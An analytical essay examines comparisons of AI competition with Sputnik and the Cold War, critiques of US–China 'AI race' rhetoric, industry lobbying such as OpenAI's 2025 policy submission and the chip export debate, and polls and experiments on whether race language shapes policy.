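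DeepSeek also released the model under an open license, so American companies could download it, study it and build on it, which they couldn't do with a Soviet satellite. This makes R1 look partly like a gift, as Rampell's title describes it. The United States is also in a different position than it was in 1957, because it can use its rival's best work for free.

A defender of the comparison could reply that Sputnik wasn't very impressive either, since, as Rampell notes, it did little more than beep. Sputnik mattered because of how Americans reacted, and R1 also drew a strong reaction at first. Siegler, in *DeepSought*, recalls that Nvidia's share price fell sharply within a week and pulled down the rest of the market. A year later, though, he thought the episode had been more of a hiccup, with some value as a lesson.

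Several writers immediately rejected the comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and Sputnik. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also denied that R1 was a Sputnik moment but still called it "a new chapter in the AI race". Its analysts thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the release with releases from three other laboratories.

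Chinese state media also objected to the comparison, at least in English. In *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, a column from the state news agency Xinhua, Shao (2026) calls it a possible "grudging compliment" that reflects zero-sum thinking. Shao argues that the two countries are natural partners because the United States is strong in original research and China in turning it into products. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blames a "Cold War mentality" among Western analysts, but in the same passage lists Chinese breakthroughs in AI, quantum communications and hypersonic systems.

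### Why nobody knows how common the comparisons are

No one seems to have published a count of references to Sputnik or the Manhattan Project in texts about AI. Imbrie and colleagues analyzed American news with a dictionary that included "Sputnik", but their report gives only a combined figure for all the terms in the competition frame. The news articles they analyzed end in 2020, so they cover the AlphaGo story but not the commission's proposal or DeepSeek.

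Even a separate figure would probably be too low, because the dictionary counted a term only if AI was mentioned within 20 characters of it. That rule would catch "AI's Sputnik moment" but miss the Council on Foreign Relations' sentence about the AlphaGo match, where about 90 characters separate "AI" from "Sputnik". A looser rule would find that sentence but also include articles about actual satellites.

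A count would also have to separate out texts that reject the comparison. Malik, CSIS, Shao and People's Daily all put "Sputnik" in a title or subheading to dispute the comparison.

The examples show that prominent people made these comparisons and, in most cases, what they hoped to achieve by making them, but not how typical those people were. Journalists reported Andreessen's remark because it was striking and he was well known. An engineer who described R1 as a good, cheap model with an interesting training method was much less likely to get a headline, and there may have been many more engineers like that.

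The same selection bias affects the longer history. Anyone who looks for "Sputnik moments" from AlphaGo to DeepSeek will find a tidy series of them, because that is what they are looking for. It is unknown how many other AI releases in those nine years drew no such comparison.

### The "AI Cold War" and its critics

He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that used or discussed the term "AI cold war", all published by 2024. There were too many non-academic texts to search systematically, so they added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They traced the term to an October 2018 article in Wired by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, who wrote that by mid-2018 talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was "pervasive in the US media".

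Thompson and Bremmer's impression is hard to reconcile with the low share of race language that Imbrie and colleagues found, even allowing for the cases the dictionary missed. The pair may have been thinking of the magazines and newspapers that people in their profession read.

Supporters of the term point to AI's military uses, growing defense investment and worsening relations between the United States and China. Critics argue that it exaggerates the Chinese threat, serves technology companies and defense contractors, and makes cooperation harder. Some recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the original Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out not to exist. Others object that the term ignores countries outside the two camps. South Korea's chief presidential adviser on AI, for instance, promotes "sovereign AI" as an option for countries wary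 of both powers.

The review is a useful guide to the arguments, but it doesn't report how many of the 62 publications took each side. Academics who put "AI cold war" in a title may also be unusually interested in criticizing the phrase, so even an exact count would be weak evidence of what politicians or the public think.

He and Heeks also note that Beijing objects to the comparison by accusing Washington of a "cold war mentality", which probably makes the narrative more popular.

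### The comparison with 1980s Japan

Kerry McInerney of Cambridge thinks the fear in these comparisons has an older source. She made the argument in an essay for the AI Now Institute before her 2024 article on the subject. *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* uses the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as its main example. The commission wrote that "we must win the AI competition" and that it "is also a values competition". It called China's use of AI a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty.

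She argues that a contest over technology can easily become one over whose civilization is superior, because nineteenth-century Europeans treated machines as a measure of how civilized a society was and used their own technical lead to justify colonial rule. She then draws on Samuel Huntington's 1993 essay "The Clash of Civilizations", which held that conflicts between civilizations were especially hard to resolve because they concern what people are, which they can't change. Seen this way, China is a threat because it exists and not only because of what its government does.

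Finally, McInerney connects the fear to the "Yellow Peril", the old idea that Asian people endanger Western civilization. One version of this idea portrays Asian workers as machine-like and suited to dull, repetitive labor. She sees the same portrayal in descriptions of China as a "human factory", an example of what scholars call techno-Orientalism, which depicts Asia as technologically powerful but not quite human.

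According to He and Heeks, McInerney noted parallels in her 2024 article with the 1980s, when many Americans saw Japan's economic and technological power as a threat and anti-Asian violence rose in the United States. In He and Heeks's summary of the wider criticism, AI race rhetoric "draws on older forms of techno-Orientalism and anti-Asian racism".

Japan is a useful comparison because it was a democracy and an American ally. If Americans described Japanese companies in the 1980s much as they now describe Chinese ones, differences in political values can't fully explain the rhetoric. Economic rivalry could, since it was present in both periods.

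McInerney says she isn't defending Chinese policy. She mentions the persecution of the Uyghurs and accepts that worries about surveillance are urgent, but she objects to treating the state, the people and the civilization as one thing. That distinction matters in reading the commission's report, because its remark about a "chilling precedent" concerns how the Chinese government uses AI, and the same sentence could be written about a European government. The racial meaning comes from the history that McInerney puts next to the quotation, and another reader might not think that history is relevant.

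A few passages can show that a historical reading is possible, but not that most talk of an AI race has racial roots or causes discrimination. He and Heeks report that Chinese American scientists felt fear and anxiety because of the China Initiative, a federal program of investigations that critics accused of racial profiling. That harm is serious, but the program had its own causes, including concern about industrial espionage, and the review doesn't isolate the effect of AI rhetoric.

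A better test would compare American articles about technological competition with the Soviet Union, Japan and China. The Soviet Union was an ideological enemy that most Americans saw as white, Japan was an Asian ally, and China is an Asian country with a communist government. Researchers could remove the countries' names and have coders label the articles. Alarm about falling behind would probably appear in all three sets, as the reaction to Sputnik suggests. Descriptions of workers as machines, or of an entire people as a threat, would support McInerney's argument if they were common in the articles about Japan and China and rare in those about the Soviet Union.

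## Who promotes race language and whether it changes policy

Several people who compared AI with Sputnik or the Manhattan Project wanted something from the US government, such as money, contracts or fewer rules. *When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Snell and Hashim, traces such requests from 2017 to 2025. In a Transformer article that draws largely on that paper, Liu argues that technology companies kept telling the same story about China but used it to support different policies over time.

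### From privacy rules to chip sales

In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". He said that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones that worked under different rules. A photographer captured his notes, which included a reply in case a senator suggested breaking up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, quotes the reply as "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

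Defense companies cited China to argue for more military work. The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, wanted an American AI program modeled on the nuclear arms race. He had also complained that technology companies were reluctant to lend their engineers to the military. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reported that Scale AI and Palantir pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

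In 2021 the NSCAI, a commission created by Congress, gave such arguments official standing. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, and many of its members came from the industry, so its final report was advocacy as well as advice. Among other things, the report recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it, continued the work in a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project calls technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore".

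The export controls of October 2022 went further than the NSCAI's recommendation on chipmaking equipment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls them a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most advanced AI. The Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024.

Opponents of AI regulation continued to invoke competition with China. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. After Trump returned to office, his administration used the race to justify deregulation and selling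 American technology abroad.

### Restricting chips and selling them

Supporters and opponents of chip exports both say their policy is how the United States wins. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants stricter limits on chip exports. If China is first to build powerful AI, he warns, it could overtake the United States in both economic and military strength. In a Hudson Institute text, David Feith argues that computing power will probably decide the contest and that the United States should therefore protect its advantage. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls misguided and says America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

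These positions fit the speakers' business interests fairly well. Nvidia loses sales when the US government restricts chip exports, whereas Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. But the positions also follow from different beliefs about how soon AGI will come and how much it matters to be first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

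Phenomenal World (2025) offers another explanation for the change in policy. American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad, and the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. On this account, officials could have changed the policy for commercial and practical reasons and then described the new policy in the same language as the old one.

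### What OpenAI asked for

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan with a 15-page submission. Transformer says the submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. Counting "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) gives 36 mentions, or 33 if phrases such as "CCP-led China" count once. The word "China" appears only three times.

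| What the mention supports | Mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No particular policy | 13 | The Communist Party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models |
| Export policy | 10 | The government should ban Chinese-made chips from certain data centers abroad |
| Copyright | 6 | Chinese developers will use copyrighted data anyway |
| Overriding state AI laws | 3 | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies |
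| Data centers and energy | 3 | Without quick action, investment will go to projects the Party backs |
| Government use of AI | 1 | China has ambitious targets for its own agencies |

Two of the mentions come from a general list of China's advantages, but they are used to argue against state laws and for freer use of copyrighted material, so the table lists them under those policies.

The first part of Transformer's claim is correct. The second is true of the five policy areas but not of every proposal within them. For example, the two pages on government use of AI don't mention China. The argument there is that approving a cloud service takes the government 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, which is a good reason for reform whatever China does. Several mentions of China under export policy only specify which countries the rules should cover.

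OpenAI uses the word "race" only once in the document, in the section on copyright. It argues that if Chinese developers can use all data and American companies lose fair use (the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission), "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses".

That conclusion holds only if data matters more than nearly everything else. Earlier in the same document, OpenAI states that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In base 10, a tenfold increase in resources adds 1, and halving them subtracts about 0.3. A company that lost half its resources would be worse off but hardly out of the race. OpenAI could reply that extra chips can't replace books and newspapers. Still, Feith thinks computing power is decisive, and OpenAI calls data decisive when asking for access to data.

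OpenAI proposes keeping advanced chips from China while loosening export limits for most other countries, which it calls "winning diffusion". Other speakers treat these as competing strategies. OpenAI would gain from both, since it competes with Chinese models and sells its own abroad.

OpenAI's submission opens with a quotation from Trump's January 2025 executive order about America's "global dominance", a goal that later appeared in the AI Action Plan. OpenAI was therefore partly repeating the administration's own language. Just Security lists many other organizations that sent proposals, including Anthropic, Google, business associations and CSET. Even a close match between the plan and OpenAI's requests would not show that OpenAI had persuaded the administration.

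### The case against the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is about a race in which two countries compete to build superintelligence and the winner dominates permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him on the assumptions behind this race, which include that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can eventually hold its lead indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he calls the idea that China is racing towards it a fiction.

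*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that the narrative of China racing to AGI "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He thinks the narrative is a dangerous fiction because it could become self-fulfilling. Chinese public texts mostly support his view on AGI, though they often discuss technological leadership.

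The claim that China is racing to develop AI could be true even if Americans are the ones promoting it, since a Chinese government that was racing in secret would have no reason to say so. Testing the claim requires evidence about China's plans and spending.

In 2023, the AI Now Institute described how companies and national security officials had used the idea of an AI race in debates over antitrust, privacy and public funding for AI. In 2021, an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Former senior defense officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations that technology companies funded or were linked to.

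In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in their race with China. The AI Now Institute replies that China has its own growing body of data protection law and has taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. Analysts disagree about whether those laws are adequate or well enforced, but the laws contradict the claim that Chinese companies can do as they like.

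Advocates of public funding contrast American free enterprise with China's state-directed economy, even though they propose that the American government direct more money to AI.

By 2025 both parties were using race language when they discussed regulation. At a Senate hearing that Abiri cites, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But politicians can also use race language when they call for rules. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards.

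### The reply

The people who warn about China may well believe what they say. Transformer grants that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and he soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. He profits from the race story, but someone who expected AI to transform the world would also want to own the companies that supply it. Similarly, people who think AI will decide wars are more likely to start defense companies, so their beliefs may explain their interests rather than result from them.

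China is also a real rival. Feith cites its world-class engineers, enormous energy resources, sophisticated companies and a government able to mobilize all of them. The Chinese government has made its target for 2030 public, and Chinese models are competitive. Graylin, who thinks parts of the race narrative are mistaken, accepts that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine".

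A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, so regulators ask for trials rather than assume the drugs are useless. Nvidia also has an interest when it argues that selling chips abroad helps America, as do critics of the race story who campaign for stricter rules on technology companies.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh holds even if China is not racing now. If the first country to build AGI could dominate permanently, a 10% chance that China will start racing later might justify keeping a lead. Governments routinely prepare for less likely threats. He could answer that preparing may make China more likely to race, which is why it is so important whether race language affects behavior.

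Even a real race wouldn't by itself justify most of the policies that speakers use it to support. For example, competition with China is a reason for Congress to reject a privacy bill only if the bill would slow American companies noticeably, Chinese companies face no similar burden, and the lost speed matters more than the privacy. The AI Now Institute disputes the claim about Chinese companies. Defenders of the race story mostly argue that the competition is real, which could be true even if the Institute is right.

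### What would show that the language changed policy

Samm Sacks told Transformer, with some exaggeration, that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The proposed ban on state AI laws failed even though its supporters warned about China.

Race language can only have changed a policy if it came before the decision. David Sacks used DeepSeek's R1 to defend the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have been a reason for the decision. The timing fits better for chips, since the NSCAI recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021 and the Biden administration acted 19 months later. But officials may have had the same worries before they read the report.

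Internal government memos or drafts showing that officials changed their preferred policy after encountering the race argument would help to separate these possibilities. The available evidence is more indirect. Transformer cites Wired's reporting that several people behind the export controls had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the NSCAI. Transformer also cites Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". This suggests that the officials took the rivalry seriously in private as well. It doesn't show that companies had persuaded them, and officials leaving office have some interest in making their record look strategic.

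Comparing similar decisions made with and without race language would also help. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law before anyone talked about an AI race, so the failure to pass one since then is weak evidence that the race argument worked. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 after the campaign about China, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. A better study would take the hundreds of AI bills that state legislators introduce each year, record which ones opponents said would help China, and check whether those failed more often than similar bills.

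The NSCAI's final report allows a rough comparison, because the commission used the rivalry with China to support recommendations that had different results. The chip controls came into force. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose to 2.25 times its 2021 level by 2024, but the commission had asked for a fivefold increase in spending. The commission also warned that a few large companies' dominance of AI threatened American competitiveness. According to the AI Now Institute, later proposals dealt with that only superficially. One of them, a national pool of computing power for researchers, would probably have rented its machines from the same companies.

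These recommendations had different results, which suggests that race language alone isn't enough to change policy. Corporate influence doesn't fully explain the difference either, since the chip controls cost Nvidia sales.

Race language is also often accompanied by political spending. A political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". If those candidates win and vote against regulation, it will be hard to tell whether the race argument or the money mattered more.

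The reversal on chip sales is probably the clearest evidence that race language doesn't determine policy by itself. Officials under both Biden and Trump talked about beating China, so that language can't explain why one administration tightened controls and the other favored exports. It may still have made it harder to propose anything that sounded like slowing down. At least once, in its July 2021 order on competition, the Biden administration rejected the argument that the answer to foreign monopolies was to tolerate domestic ones.

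### What experiments and polls add

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research center then at Oxford, describes one of the few relevant experiments. The participants, all American adults, read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others also read an argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or a message about humanity's common interests. All participants then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

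The argument for staying ahead made little difference. Only the warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%, apparently a relative fall in the average score rather than 27 percentage points. People who read the warning were also more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives, whereas the other groups agreed with both to a similar degree.

This is some evidence that criticizing the race can change opinion more than promoting it. But the experiment can't show how race language compares with no race language, because the comparison group had read about an arms race too. It also tested only one short message, on members of the public, before ChatGPT's release. Policymakers who have heard the argument repeatedly for years might react differently.

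*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies behavior in a two-player game where risky actions speed up a player's progress but add to that player's private risk. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. If real developers respond similarly, telling them that a rival is ahead could be harmful even if the claim is false. But the experiment examines players' positions in the game, not rhetoric. Researchers could test rhetoric by giving players in identical positions different descriptions of the game.

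Polls suggest that the public has heard the race story but doesn't accept every conclusion that politicians draw from it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many said China was ahead as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that men and older people rated American leadership as more important than women and younger people did. These views broadly match the White House's framing, as RAND says, but people could hold them without having heard it.

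Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. People can want their country to lead without wanting to give up safety rules for it. However, poll respondents don't bear the consequences of their choice, and they might answer differently after a Chinese breakthrough.

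### The researchers' own interests

Some organizations that study race language have also taken part in the debate. CSET produced the main counts of race language in news coverage, and Transformer names it among the organizations that shaped Biden's chip restrictions. Matheny was CSET's founding director.

This is a reason to be careful with CSET's interpretations, such as its claim that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated, but it doesn't make CSET's counts wrong. The people who helped design the export controls were mostly not the ones who counted phrases. Andrew Imbrie, who worked on the counts, had also co-written a paper on AI safety among the great powers, which is listed in the notes to CSET's first study. CSET also reported that the share of race language was falling after 2015, which someone who wanted to exaggerate the race would be unlikely to report.

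Transformer discloses a related conflict of interest. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND and supports the center where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu's article criticizes several of these organizations and names the foundation as an influence on policy, so the funding evidently didn't prevent criticism, though outsiders can't tell whether it softened any. Shakeel Hashim, one of the paper's four authors, also edits Transformer, so the article summarizes the paper's argument but isn't an independent check on it.
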